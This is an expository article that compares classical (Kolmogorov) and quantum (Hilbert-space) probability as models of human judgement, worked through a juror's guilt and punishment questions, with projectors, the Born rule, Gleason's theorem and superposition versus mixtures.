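# Quantum and classical probability in models of human judgement: sample spaces, Hilbert spaces and superposition

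## The juror's question and the classical sample space

Classical probability theory and quantum probability theory are two sets of rules for assigning probabilities to uncertain events. The classical rules are the familiar ones for dice and cards, and most models of human judgement use them. Physicists developed the quantum rules in the 1920s to predict the behaviour of atoms and electrons. Since the 1990s, a small community of psychologists, physicists and computer scientists has tried using the quantum rules to model how people answer survey questions or choose between gambles. This field is called quantum cognition.

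*Quantum Models of Cognition and Decision*, a leading textbook by Busemeyer and Bruza, introduces its subject with a juror who has heard the evidence in a trial and must say whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The example suits the classical theory just as well, because the question has only two answers. In the book, a prosecutor tries to predict the verdict, so he assigns a probability to each answer. The probabilities below concern the juror's answer. Whether the defendant committed the crime is a separate question, to which she may assign a probability of her own.

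### Outcomes, events and Kolmogorov's axioms

The classical treatment starts from a sample space, the set of all possible outcomes, exactly one of which occurs. For the juror, it is {Guilty, Innocent}. For a roll of a die, the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Consistent Histories Approach to Quantum Mechanics*, it has six members.

An event is anything that can have a probability, which in the classical theory means a subset of the sample space. The event occurs when the outcome belongs to the subset. For a die roll, the event "an even number" is the subset {2, 4, 6}. The juror's sample space has only four subsets: {Guilty}, {Innocent}, the whole space, which is certain to occur, and the empty set, which cannot occur.

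Because events are sets, set operations can express "and", "or" and "not". The intersection of A and B contains the outcomes in both, and represents "A and B". The union contains the outcomes in A, in B or in both, and represents "A or B". The complement of A contains the outcomes outside A, and represents "not A". If A is "an even number" and B is "more than three", then A and B is {4, 6}, A or B is {2, 4, 5, 6}, and not A is {1, 3, 5}.

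The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov put probability on this footing in a German monograph of 1933. Kolmogorov (1950), in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, the English translation, lists five axioms for the finite case:

1. The union, intersection and difference of any two events are also events.
2. The whole sample space is an event.
3. Every event A has a probability Pr(A), a real number that is never negative.
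4. The probability of the whole sample space is 1.
5. If A and B have no outcome in common, then Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B).

A sixth axiom deals with infinite sample spaces and is not needed for the juror's question. Kolmogorov calls two events with no common outcome "incompatible", but quantum theorists use that word for something quite different, so such events are called "mutually exclusive" here.

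"Guilty" and "innocent" are mutually exclusive and together make up the sample space, so axioms 4 and 5 give Pr(innocent) = 1 − Pr(guilty). The same reasoning shows that the empty set, the complement of the whole space, has probability 0.

Under the axioms, the modeller may assign any non-negative probabilities to the outcomes in a finite sample space, as long as they add up to 1. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of its outcomes. Moreira and Wichert (2014), in *Interference Effects in Quantum Belief Networks*, use the same juror example and set Pr(guilty) at 0.5 when she knows nothing about the case. Choosing 0.9 for guilty and 0.1 for not guilty would also satisfy the axioms.

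### Two questions in one table

Suppose the court also asks the juror whether to punish the defendant. Each outcome must now include both answers, so the sample space grows to four outcomes: guilty and punish, guilty and do not punish, innocent and punish, innocent and do not punish. The number of events rises from four to sixteen. Here is one way to assign the probabilities.

| | Punish | Do not punish | Total |
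|---|---|---|---|
| **Guilty** | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| **Innocent** | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| **Total** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The numbers are invented, but they can be read as frequencies. According to Kolmogorov, if the same conditions recur a great many times, the share of occasions on which A occurs will differ very little from Pr(A). Among 800 jurors who have heard the same evidence and lean the same way, about 300 would answer "guilty" and "punish". About 100 would answer "guilty" but "do not punish", perhaps because they think the man has suffered enough. Another 100 would answer "innocent" but still want him punished for something else that came out in court. The other 300 would answer "innocent" and "do not punish".

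The event "guilty" had one outcome in the small space and now has two, so its probability is the sum along the row, 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2.

Now let the juror answer "guilty", and let the prosecutor ask how likely she is to punish. He strikes out the innocent row. The two cells that remain add up to only 1/2, so he divides each by 1/2 to make them add up to 1 again. This is conditional probability, the probability of B given A:

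Pr(B | A) = Pr(A and B) / Pr(A)

In the table, Pr(punish | guilty) = (3/8) / (1/2) = 3/4, so 300 of the 400 jurors who say "guilty" also punish. For jurors who say "innocent", Pr(punish | innocent) = (1/8) / (1/2) = 1/4. Kolmogorov shows that conditional probabilities also obey the axioms, and that Pr(A | A) = 1.

Neither the table nor the formula represents the order of the questions. "Guilty and punish" and "punish and guilty" are the same intersection, so they correspond to the same cell and have the same probability, 3/8.

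The conjunction rule is that "A and B" is never more probable than A. The proof takes one step. Every outcome in A lies either in B or outside it, so A splits into two mutually exclusive parts, and axiom 5 gives

Pr(A) = Pr(A and B) + Pr(A and not B).

The last term cannot be negative, so Pr(A and B) cannot exceed Pr(A). In the table, Pr(A and B) is 3/8 and Pr(A) is 1/2. The inequality holds for any other choice of probabilities, because the proof does not depend on the particular numbers.

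Splitting B instead of A gives the law of total probability:

Pr(B) = Pr(A and B) + Pr(not A and B)

For the juror, Pr(punish) = Pr(guilty and punish) + Pr(innocent and punish) = 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. This sum relies on the distributive rule for sets. "Punish" is the same set as "punish, and either guilty or innocent", which is the same as "punish and guilty, or punish and innocent". Kolmogorov states the law of total probability for any number of mutually exclusive alternatives that together fill the space.

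Experimenters mostly use the law in its conditional form:

Pr(B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B | A) + Pr(not A) × Pr(B | not A)

With the juror's numbers this is 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2. Pr(punish) is a weighted average of 3/4 and 1/4, so it must lie between them whatever share of jurors think the man guilty. A psychologist can therefore test the law without knowing that share.

### One space for every event

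The axioms do not require both questions to belong in one table. The step from two outcomes to four introduced that assumption by placing every juror in exactly one of the four cells. If the court asks a juror only about punishment, she never gives a verdict, but the table still places her in the guilty row or the innocent row. The sum 3/8 + 1/8 makes sense for jurors like her only if each one who answers "punish" belongs to one row or the other.

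Busemeyer and Bruza call this assumption unicity, meaning that all events can be composed from a single sample space. They take the word from the physicist Robert Griffiths, who uses it more broadly in *The New Quantum Logic* (2013) for the idea that the world has one true description. In *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'*, Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos (2009) describe the single sample space as the "hidden" assumption of classical models and interpret it psychologically to mean that a person uses one common set of features to think about either question. A juror might weigh guilt by alibis and fingerprints, and punishment by remorse and the defendant's children. Unicity then means that every combination of these considerations is represented in her mind and has its own probability.

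Nobody has reason to notice the assumption with dice because, as Griffiths explains, a single description is enough for any discussion that involves only classical physics. Whether one is also enough for a juror's opinions is an empirical question.

Kolmogorov attaches each sample space to a definite set of conditions that can recur, such as tossing a coin twice. Asking a juror both questions and asking only about punishment are different conditions, so the axioms do not require the same sample space for both. Busemeyer and Trueblood grant this in a footnote in *Theoretical and empirical reasons for considering the application of quantum probability theory*, but they object that Kolmogorov left no principle for relating the separate experiments.

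Suppose one group of jurors answers both questions and another answers only the second, and the two sets of figures together break the law of total probability. This result would contradict the assumption that one joint probability table covers both groups, but not the axioms of probability. A modeller could use a separate table for each group and remain entirely classical, though she would then need some further theory to get from one to the other.

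### Why some psychologists looked elsewhere

The mathematician Laplace described probability theory as "nothing but common sense reduced to calculation". If he was right, people with common sense should roughly follow it. In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman collected cases in which people do not. For example, people judge some conjunctions more probable than one of their parts, and some of their choices break the law of total probability. Tversky and Kahneman treated such answers as errors and explained them by heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work well but sometimes mislead people.

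Others suspected that the fault lay in the classical standard. According to *Modeling Human Decision-making* (2018), an overview of the work of a group in Brussels, researchers had assumed for years, often without saying so, that sets and operations on sets could model human judgement, and the findings show that they generally cannot. Pothos and Busemeyer (2021), in *Quantum Cognition*, more carefully call the findings hard, though not impossible, to reconcile with classical models. They recommend the quantum rules as a middle course, looser than the classical axioms but more systematic than a collection of separate heuristics. Their position is more defensible, since a violation is evidence only against a particular classical model with a particular sample space.

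Busemeyer and Bruza also argue from economy. If each player in a game has three possible moves, a single sample space needs 3² = 9 joint probabilities for two players and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 for ten. A mind with limited resources could hardly store so large a table, whereas in a quantum model all the players can share one three-dimensional space. The argument has some force against a full classical table, but few classical modellers use one. As Busemeyer and Bruza acknowledge, Bayesian networks shrink the table by assuming that many of the variables are independent given the rest, so economy alone does not settle which theory is better.

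John von Neumann published an alternative to classical probability in 1932, a year before Kolmogorov's monograph, in his mathematical formulation of quantum mechanics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his formulation assigns probabilities to subspaces of a Hilbert space (a vector space in which lengths and angles are defined) rather than to subsets of a list of possible outcomes. Niels Bohr, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, suggested early on that some of its principles might apply to human knowledge, but decades passed before anyone worked out a model for psychological data.

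Aerts and Aerts (1995), in *Applications of quantum statistics in psychological studies of decision processes*, made one of the first attempts to apply quantum statistics to human decisions. They wanted to bring the observer into statistics and judged classical probability inadequate for this. They used what they called the epsilon-model, which also covers situations between classical and quantum statistics, rather than simply adopting von Neumann's rules. Robert Bordley, Andrei Khrennikov, and Harald Atmanspacher and his colleagues published further proposals between 1998 and 2002. According to Pothos and Busemeyer, the wider application to experimental data began with a 2009 special issue of the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology*. Busemeyer and Bruza published a textbook in 2012 and a second edition, with every chapter rewritten, in 2025.

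The programme uses the mathematics of quantum theory without the physics. Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors*, say they do not claim that the brain is a quantum computer, and Busemeyer and Bruza call themselves agnostic about whether quantum processes occur in the brain. Mathematics from physics is often used this way. Diffusion models began as descriptions of molecules jostling in a liquid, and people now use them for share prices and epidemics. A quantum model of a juror might contain a parameter with the same role as Planck's constant, but it would not have the physical value.

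## Events as subspaces of a Hilbert space

In von Neumann's scheme the juror still has two possible answers, but each is represented by a direction in a plane instead of an item on a list. Her state of mind is represented by an arrow in the same plane. The closer the arrow lies to a direction, the more probable that answer is.

### Vectors, lengths and right angles

A vector in the plane is a pair of numbers (a, b), which one can picture as an arrow from the origin to the point with those coordinates. Adding two vectors means adding their components. Multiplying a vector by a number stretches or shrinks it, and a negative number also reverses its direction.

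The inner product of (a, b) and (c, d) is the number ac + bd. A vector's inner product with itself is a² + b², which by Pythagoras's theorem is the square of its length. Two vectors are at right angles when their inner product is 0. If both vectors have length one, their inner product is the cosine of the angle between them.

A Hilbert space is a vector space with an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. Spaces with infinitely many dimensions must also meet a technical condition, but the juror's space has only two dimensions, so it doesn't apply. Physicists usually let a vector's components be complex numbers, and Moreira and Wichert do the same for the juror. The complex factors cancel when they compute Pr(guilty), so real numbers are enough here.

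Let G = (1, 0) stand for "guilty" and I = (0, 1) for "innocent". Each vector has length one, and their inner product is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, so they are at right angles. They form a basis because every vector in the plane is a weighted sum of the two: (a, b) = aG + bI.

A subspace is a set of vectors that contains every sum and every multiple of its members. The subspaces of the plane are the whole plane, every straight line through the origin, and the set containing only the zero vector (0, 0). In quantum probability, these subspaces are the events. "Guilty" is the line through G, and "innocent" is the line through I. The plane has infinitely many events, because lines run through the origin at every angle, whereas the sample space {Guilty, Innocent} had only four.

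### Projectors and the Born rule

A state vector of length one represents the juror's state of mind before she answers. Suppose the evidence has left her evenly balanced, with the state S+ = (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71). This vector lies between G and I, at 45° to each. It is a superposition, a weighted sum of the answer vectors that lies along neither of them.

A projector is the operation that drops a vector perpendicularly onto a subspace, much as the midday sun drops a stick's shadow onto the ground. For a subspace of the plane, it takes the form of a 2 by 2 matrix. The projectors for "guilty" and "innocent" are

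```
M(G) = [ 1  0 ]        M(I) = [ 0  0 ]
       [ 0  0 ]               [ 0  1 ]
```

The first projector keeps a vector's G component and removes the rest, and the second does the same for I. Applying either one twice has the same effect as applying it once, because after one application only the component it keeps is left.

Under the Born rule, the probability of an event is the squared length of the state's projection onto the event's subspace. For S+ and "guilty", the calculation has two steps.

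1. Multiply M(G) by S+. The top row gives 1 × 1/√2 + 0 × 1/√2 = 1/√2, and the bottom row gives 0. The projection is (1/√2, 0).
2. Square its length: (1/√2)² + 0² = 1/2.

So Pr(guilty) = 0.5. The same steps with M(I) give the projection (0, 1/√2) and Pr(innocent) = 0.5.

The two probabilities add up to 1 because the two projections are the short sides of a right-angled triangle whose long side is the state vector, which has length 1. The lengths of the projections, 0.71 each, add up to 1.42, but by Pythagoras's theorem their squares add up to 1, as they do for every state vector in the plane. More generally, if two subspaces are perpendicular, the probability of the subspace they span together is the sum of their separate probabilities. This is the counterpart of Kolmogorov's fifth axiom, with perpendicular subspaces in place of sets that share no outcome.

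For a single question, the quantum rules can match any classical probability. A prosecutor who puts Pr(guilty) at 0.9 can use the state (√0.9, √0.1) or (√0.9, −√0.1), since squaring removes the sign. The sign matters only when he asks the juror a different question.

### "Not", "and" and "or"

Representing events as subspaces requires replacements for the set operations of complement, intersection and union. Birkhoff and von Neumann (1936) worked these out for physical measurements in *The Logic of Quantum Mechanics*, and models in quantum cognition use the same operations.

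"Not A" is the set of all vectors perpendicular to A, so in the plane "not guilty" is the line through I. The set of all vectors outside the line through G would not work, because it is not a subspace. For example, S+ = (1, 1)/√2 and S− = (1, −1)/√2 both lie outside that line, but their sum, (√2, 0), lies on it.

"A and B" is the overlap of the two subspaces, which is always a subspace itself.

"A or B" is the span of A and B, the set of all sums of a vector in A and a vector in B. Their union is not always a subspace. For example, the lines through G and I form a cross that does not contain S+, although S+ is the sum of a vector on each line. The span of the two lines is the whole plane, so "guilty or innocent" has probability 1 in the state S+, even though S+ lies on neither line. With sets, by contrast, every outcome in "A or B" belongs to A or to B.

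Birkhoff and von Neumann chose these operations because a subspace contains the states in which one can predict the corresponding answer with certainty. If A lies inside B, then any state that makes A certain also makes B certain, and in every state A is at most as probable as B. The overlap of A and B lies inside A, so it is never more probable than A, and the classical conjunction rule still holds when "and" means overlap. To explain why some people rank a conjunction above one of its parts, a quantum account therefore has to treat "and" as one judgement followed by another.

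### A second question in the same plane

The classical table made room for the question of punishment by doubling the number of outcomes. The quantum model can leave the plane as it is and add a second pair of axes, turned by 30°:

P = (√3/2, 1/2) for "punish" and N = (−1/2, √3/2) for "do not punish".

Each has length one, since 3/4 + 1/4 = 1, and their inner product is −√3/4 + √3/4 = 0. They are as good a basis as G and I. The projector for "punish" is

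```
M(P) = [ 3/4    √3/4 ]
       [ √3/4   1/4  ]
```

For a line, a quicker way to get the same probability is to square the inner product of the state with the line's unit vector. A juror whose state is G will punish with probability (√3/2)² = 3/4, and one whose state is I with probability (1/2)² = 1/4. These equal the conditional probabilities in the classical table. The evenly balanced juror, however, has an inner product with P of (√3/2 + 1/2)/√2 ≈ 0.966, so she will punish with probability 0.933. Her probability for N is 0.067, and the two again add up to 1.

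Probabilities add within each pair of axes but not across pairs. In the state S+, Pr(guilty) + Pr(punish) is 0.5 + 0.933, which is more than 1, although the lines through G and P meet only at the zero vector. Two events are exclusive, in the sense that makes their probabilities add, only if they are perpendicular.

The second pair of axes also breaks a law of classical logic. The distributive law says that, for any three events,

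A and (B or C) = (A and B) or (A and C).

The law of total probability relies on the distributive law. With A as "guilty", B as "punish" and C as "do not punish", the table gives both sides of the distributive law, first using the sets and probabilities of the classical table, then using subspaces and the state S+.

| Event | As sets | As subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| P or N | whole sample space, 1 | whole plane, 1 |
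| G and (P or N) | guilty row, 1/2 | line through G, 1/2 |
| G and P | one cell, 3/8 | zero vector, 0 |
| G and N | one cell, 1/8 | zero vector, 0 |
| (G and P) or (G and N) | guilty row, 1/2 | zero vector, 0 |

With sets, the guilty row is the union of its two cells. With subspaces, the line through G meets each of the lines through P and N only at the origin, so joining the two intersections gives only the zero vector, not the line through G.

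The zeros in the last column mean that no single state makes both "guilty" and "punish" certain. A juror can still give both answers, and three quarters of the jurors in state G would go on to punish. In their psychological interpretation, Busemeyer and Wang (2015) describe a judge who can decide in favour of punishment while remaining unresolved about guilt, a possibility the classical table cannot represent.

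Birkhoff and von Neumann illustrated the failure of the distributive law with a particle and an imaginary plane in ordinary space. One test can find the particle on one side of the plane or the other, and a different test can find it in a state symmetric about the plane. "Symmetric, and on one side or the other" is the same as "symmetric", but "symmetric and on this side" and "symmetric and on that side" are both impossible. Birkhoff and von Neumann concluded that the distributive law was the weakest link in the algebra of logic, whereas earlier critics had mostly attacked the laws of negation.

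The lecture notes *Quantum logic formalism* explain that the law still holds when all the events concern measurements that one can make together, and that it fails because applying two projectors in different orders may give different results. Applying M(G) and then M(P) to a vector leaves it on the line through P, while the reverse order leaves it on the line through G.

A weaker law, called the modular law, still holds in the juror's plane and in every space of finite dimension. Under this law, "A or (B and C)" equals "(A or B) and C" whenever A lies inside C. The law fails in Hilbert spaces of infinite dimension, and Birkhoff and von Neumann valued it enough to look for alternatives to those spaces. *The birth of quantum logic* (Rédei, 2007) reconstructs their reasoning from von Neumann's letters of 1935. This failure does not affect psychological models, which use few dimensions. But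 Birkhoff and von Neumann closed with a question that does apply to these models, which is what experimental meaning "and" and "or" could have when two tests cannot be carried out together. No question a court could ask the juror corresponds to the overlap of "guilty" and "punish", and that is a good reason for psychologists to work with answers given in turn.

### Events of more than one dimension

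So far we have represented each answer by a line. We can also represent an answer by a plane or a larger subspace, and in a serious model an answer usually needs more than a line.

The classical table can be represented in a space with four perpendicular axes, one for each cell: guilty and punish, guilty and do not punish, innocent and punish, innocent and do not punish. The juror's state is the vector (√(3/8), √(1/8), √(1/8), √(3/8)). "Guilty" is the plane spanned by the first two axes. Projecting the state onto it keeps the first two components and replaces the others with zeros, so Pr(guilty) = 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. "Punish" is the plane spanned by the first and third axes. It overlaps with "guilty" in the first axis, so Pr(guilty and punish) = 3/8. This representation reproduces all the numbers in the table, and the distributive law holds, because every event is spanned by axes from a single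 set. Spans and overlaps of such events work exactly like unions and intersections of sets. The modeller departs from classical probability only by letting different questions have different axes.

Ordinary answers also cover many more specific ones. In *Can quantum probability provide a new direction for cognitive modeling?*, Pothos and Busemeyer (2013) suggest that the most elementary emotions would each occupy a line, and their number would help determine the dimension of the space. A general emotion such as happiness would occupy a subspace of many dimensions. Similarly, a juror may think a man guilty because of the fingerprints or because he had a motive, and a single line cannot represent these two thoughts separately. In *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme*, Pothos, Trueblood and colleagues call the flat picture with one line for each answer a "caricature" used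 for explanation.

There is also evidence against models in which every answer is a line. The models assume that a juror who has just answered "guilty" is in the state G. Her probability of answering "punish" next depends only on the angle between the two lines, which is the same from either side. Hence

Pr(punish | guilty) = Pr(guilty | punish).

Physicists call this the law of reciprocity. Classical probability has no such law. For example, suppose that of 100 jurors, 30 answer "guilty" and "punish", 10 "guilty" and "do not punish", 30 "innocent" and "punish", and 30 "innocent" and "do not punish". Then Pr(punish | guilty) is 30/40, but Pr(guilty | punish) is 30/60.

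Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015) showed in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* that, in a model with two yes-or-no questions, the law lets a single number fix all eight conditional probabilities, four for each order of asking. In the juror's plane that number is the 30° angle. Four of the probabilities are then 3/4, including Pr(innocent | do not punish), and the other four are 1/4. They call these constraints the Grand Reciprocity equations. When they tested the equations against substantial sets of existing data on pairs of questions, most cases violated them.

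If everyone has the same axes, differences between jurors' initial states cannot explain the simple model's failure, since the equations do not depend on the initial state. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues believe that the equations also hold when the angle varies from person to person, but their argument gives each person equal weight. In real data, only the people who answered "guilty" enter the figure for Pr(punish | guilty). Suppose that the angle between the two questions is small for jurors inclined to say "guilty" and larger for the others. The equations then hold for each juror but fail for the pooled answers. The test is therefore strong evidence against a model with one angle for everybody, but weaker evidence against a model in which the angle varies.

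*Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016) extends the objection to models of cases in which people overrate the probability of a conjunction. *Towards a new quantum cognition model* (2016) replies that the test the models failed used the share of people who gave each answer, whereas some models describe the probability that a person reports. At the time, nobody had tested reported probabilities for the same symmetry. The reply applies only to models of reported probabilities, so it does not cover a model of the juror's verdict.

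The law of reciprocity need not hold for subspaces of more than one dimension. Suppose "guilty" is a line G and "punish" is a plane at 45° to it. A juror in state G will punish with probability cos² 45° = 1/2. A juror who has answered "punish" may be anywhere in the plane, perhaps at right angles to G, in which case her probability of answering "guilty" is 0. Larger subspaces therefore give the modeller more freedom to fit the data, but the model no longer makes a sharp prediction. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues suggest a way to recover it. If a broad answer really does consist of elementary ones, an experimenter could ask about those directly, and the reciprocity equations should hold for them.

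### Gleason's theorem

The mathematician Andrew Gleason proved in 1957 that the Born rule is the only possible probability rule for the subspaces of a Hilbert space with three or more dimensions. If every subspace has a probability between 0 and 1, the whole space has probability 1, and the probabilities of perpendicular subspaces add, then some state gives exactly these probabilities under the Born rule. The state may be a single vector or a mixture, which expresses ordinary ignorance about which of several vectors is the right one. The theorem covers real spaces as well as complex ones, according to nLab's *Gleason's theorem*.

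The exception is a two-dimensional space, such as the juror's plane. Each line in the plane has exactly one line perpendicular to it, so the two probabilities in each such pair need only add up to 1. As nLab describes, one can choose any probabilities for the lines in the first quarter-turn and give each remaining line 1 minus the probability of the line perpendicular to it.

*A Gleason-type theorem for qubits based on mixtures of projective measurements* (Wright and Weigert, 2019) gives a simple example of probabilities on the lines of a plane that no state in the plane produces by the Born rule. One line has probability 1, its perpendicular has 0, and every other line has 1/2, so every perpendicular pair adds up to 1. If the line with probability 1 is "punish", the juror is certain to punish and Pr(guilty) is 1/2. But only the state P makes punishment certain, and in that state the Born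 rule gives Pr(guilty) as 3/4.

This example fails in three dimensions. If a line A has probability 1, every line perpendicular to A must have probability 0, because the probabilities of three mutually perpendicular lines must add up to 1. Let B and C be two of these lines with probability 0, at right angles to each other. The two diagonals between A and B are perpendicular to each other and to C, so their probabilities must add up to 1. If all the remaining lines have equal probability, that probability must therefore be 1/2. But three mutually perpendicular lines can also all be at the same angle to A, like the legs of a tripod, and their probabilities would then add up to 3/2. In three dimensions each line belongs to many perpendicular sets, so the probability assigned to one line constrains all the others, whereas in the plane it constrains only the line perpendicular to it.

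Pothos and Busemeyer cite Gleason's theorem as showing that the quantum way of assigning probabilities to subspaces is unique. They do not mention the exception for two-dimensional spaces, though their opening illustration is two-dimensional. In the juror's plane, the Born rule is a separate assumption. If jurors were certain to punish but evenly divided about guilt, that would refute the Born rule with these axes, but not the idea that events are lines in a plane.

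There are two ways to close the gap. One is to treat the plane as a slice of a larger space, as a realistic model would anyway. Gleason's theorem then applies to the whole space and so fixes the probabilities in the slice. The other is to strengthen the assumptions. Wright and Weigert let the experimenter pick the measurement at random, for instance by tossing a coin, and represent the random choice by the average of the projectors involved. Random choices with the same average must then give the same probabilities. Their 1, 0 and 1/2 assignment breaks this requirement, giving 1/4 for one random choice and 1/2 for another with the same average. With this requirement, the Born rule follows in two dimensions as well.

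Both remedies rely on assumptions that are harder to justify for a juror than for an electron. Gleason's theorem requires a probability for every line in the space, but a court asks only a few questions, and most lines correspond to none of them. The theorem also assumes that the probability of "guilty" does not depend on which perpendicular alternatives the court offers with it, whether "innocent" alone or both "innocent because of the alibi" and "innocent for some other reason". Kolmogorov's axioms imply the same condition for sets. Experiments have to test whether people's answers satisfy it.

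## Superposition and ordinary ignorance

Half of all jurors in the state S+ answer "guilty". The proportion is the same in a pool where half the jurors have privately decided on guilt and the other half on innocence. These are different situations in the quantum model, although asking only about guilt would not reveal the difference.

### What is in superposition

A juror's state of mind is in superposition only relative to a particular question. S+ is a superposition relative to guilt because it equals (1/√2)G + (1/√2)I. Relative to punishment, the same vector is 0.966P + 0.259N, which is also a superposition but with unequal weights. Even G, the state in which a juror is certain to answer "guilty", is a superposition relative to punishment because it equals (√3/2)P − (1/2)N. A juror in state S+ would be certain of the answer to any question whose axes are S+ and S−.

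The defendant either committed the crime or did not, and a model of the juror's answers does not affect which. Neither he nor any event is in superposition. The event "guilty", for example, is the line through G whatever the juror thinks.

Descriptions of superposition in the literature are often loose. Moreira and Wichert describe the state vector as "comprising the occurrence of all events", and write that all of a person's beliefs occur in the mind at once until she decides. This suggests that a juror can think a man both guilty and innocent, but the lines for the two answers meet only at the zero vector, so "guilty and innocent" has probability 0 in every state. Pothos and Busemeyer write more carefully that a person in a superposition of happy and unhappy is neither, and has only the potential to settle on one or the other.

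*The basic ideas of quantum mechanics* (2025) traces the confusion to the picture of overlapping water waves. Two definite water waves add up to an equally definite third wave, whereas adding the vectors G and I gives a vector that is indefinite exactly where they differ. An answer restores the distinction between G and I.

### Three ways to reach 0.5

The weights in a superposition are its amplitudes, and under the Born rule their squared sizes are the probabilities. The state S− = (1, −1)/√2 has amplitudes 1/√2 and −1/√2, so it too gives Pr(guilty) = 0.5. Amplitudes may be complex numbers, which have a size and a direction, called the phase. The minus sign in S− is a simple example of a phase. The Born rule uses only the sizes, so changing the phases leaves Pr(guilty) at 0.5.

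A mixture can give 0.5 as well. Suppose half the jurors are in state G and half in state I, and the prosecutor does not know which kind he faces. The mixture represents his ignorance, and the probability of any answer is its average over the two kinds of juror. For "guilty" the average is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5.

Repeating the question does not help him tell the three cases apart, because a juror who has just answered "guilty" is in state G, whatever state she started in, and gives the same answer again. He has to ask about punishment instead.

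- From S+, the probability is 0.933, as before.
- From S−, the inner product with P is (√3/2 − 1/2)/√2 ≈ 0.259, and its square is 0.067.
- In the mixture, jurors in state G punish with probability 3/4 and jurors in state I with probability 1/4, and the average is 0.5.

| State | Pr(guilty) | Pr(punish) | Of 800 jurors, number who punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| S+ | 0.5 | 0.933 | about 746 |
| S− | 0.5 | 0.067 | about 54 |
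| Half G, half I | 0.5 | 0.5 | 400 |

The mixture reproduces the classical table. No state vector can represent the mixture for every possible question, so theorists use a density matrix, a square array of numbers that can describe either a state vector or a mixture. For a state vector (a, b) with real components, the top row is a², ab and the bottom row is ab, b². The matrix for a mixture is the average of the matrices of its vectors.

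```
S+ = [ 1/2  1/2 ]    S− = [  1/2  −1/2 ]    mixture = [ 1/2   0  ]
     [ 1/2  1/2 ]         [ −1/2   1/2 ]              [  0   1/2 ]
```

The diagonal entries are Pr(guilty) and Pr(innocent), and they are the same in all three matrices. Pr(punish) is found by multiplying each entry by the matching entry of the projector M(P) and adding the four products. The diagonal entries contribute 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2 in every case. The off-diagonal entries together contribute 0.433 for S+, −0.433 for S− and nothing for the mixture. The projectors for "guilty" and "innocent" have zeros off the diagonal, so asking about guilt cannot distinguish the three states.

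Neither the guilt question nor any question compatible with it can distinguish a superposition from its matching mixture. Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) point out in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* that if all questions are compatible, the two are different ways of writing the same probabilities. In *Quantum-Like Models of Cognition and Decision Making*, Asano, Basieva and Khrennikov (2026) interpret the off-diagonal entries as a measure of how strongly the alternatives interfere while a person holds them all in mind.

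A result of 0.5 for punishment would not show that the jurors had made up their minds about guilt. If half of a pool of 800 jurors were in S+ and half in S−, averaging the matrices for the two states would cancel the off-diagonal entries and leave the same matrix as the half-G, half-I mixture. About 373 of the first 400 jurors would punish and about 27 of the second 400, making 400 again. No question could distinguish this pool, in which nobody has settled on a verdict, from one in which everybody has. A superposition can also go undetected because of its phase. The state (1, i)/√2, where i is the square root of −1, gives 0.5 for both "guilty" and "punish", and only a third question, with complex numbers in its axes, would distinguish it from the mixture.

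Brody and colleagues apply the distinction to someone guessing the result of a coin toss. A coin that has landed out of sight shows heads with probability b and tails with probability 1 − b, so its state is a mixture. They argue that the guesser's state of mind is a superposition, with amplitudes √b and √(1 − b), until she chooses.

They suggest testing this with two questions, A and B, that earlier experiments have shown to be incompatible. The questions should also be unfamiliar, because people who had considered them before might already be in a mixture. Half the participants answer A and then B, and the other half answer only B. If people start in a mixture of the answers to A, answering A first cannot change the overall figures for B. But of 800 jurors in S+, 746 would punish if asked only about punishment, and only 400 would if they gave a verdict first. Brody and colleagues believe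 that published experiments on question order have already found such gaps, and therefore superposition.

Inferring a superposition from a gap is sound if people obey the quantum rules. Otherwise a gap has more ordinary explanations. For example, a juror who has just declared the man innocent may feel foolish punishing him, even if she would have punished him had nobody asked for a verdict. Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, show that even simple deterministic models can reproduce all the effects that quantum modellers cite. A gap is therefore good evidence that answering A affects the later judgement, but much weaker evidence that people began in a superposition.

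### Updating after an answer

Suppose the juror has answered "guilty" and the judge immediately asks again. What is the probability that she now answers "innocent"?

The classical method is to condition on her first answer. No outcome is both guilty and innocent, so

Pr(innocent | guilty) = Pr(innocent and guilty) / Pr(guilty) = 0 / 0.5 = 0.

The quantum method is collapse, which replaces the state by its normalised projection. Starting from S+:

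1. Project S+ onto the line through G. The result is (1/√2, 0).
2. Divide by its length, 1/√2, to get a vector of length one. The result is (1, 0), which is G.
3. Project G onto the line through I. The result is the zero vector, so the probability is 0.

The two theories agree, and starting from S− or the mixture would make no difference. The general quantum formula is Lüders' rule, named after the physicist Gerhart Lüders:

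Pr(B | A) = |M(B) M(A) S|² / |M(A) S|²

The bars stand for length, so the numerator is the squared length of the state after projection onto A and then onto B. The denominator is Pr(A). If A and B belong to compatible questions, projecting onto one and then the other is the same as projecting onto their overlap. The numerator is then Pr(A and B), and the rule becomes the classical formula. The two rules also give the same result whenever B lies inside A, even if B belongs to a question that is incompatible with others.

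In the four-axis version of the juror's table, projecting her state onto the plane for "guilty" and normalising gives (√(3/4), √(1/4), 0, 0). Squaring the nonzero entries gives 3/4 and 1/4, the same conditional probabilities as in the classical table.

Brody and colleagues explain why projection and Bayes' rule are so alike. Many states would make "guilty" certain, and the normalised projection is the one at the smallest angle to the old state. Collapse is therefore the smallest change of mind that fits the answer, and squaring the components of the new vector gives the same probabilities as Bayes' rule. Incompatible questions have no joint table that contains Pr(A and B), but projection still gives an updated state.

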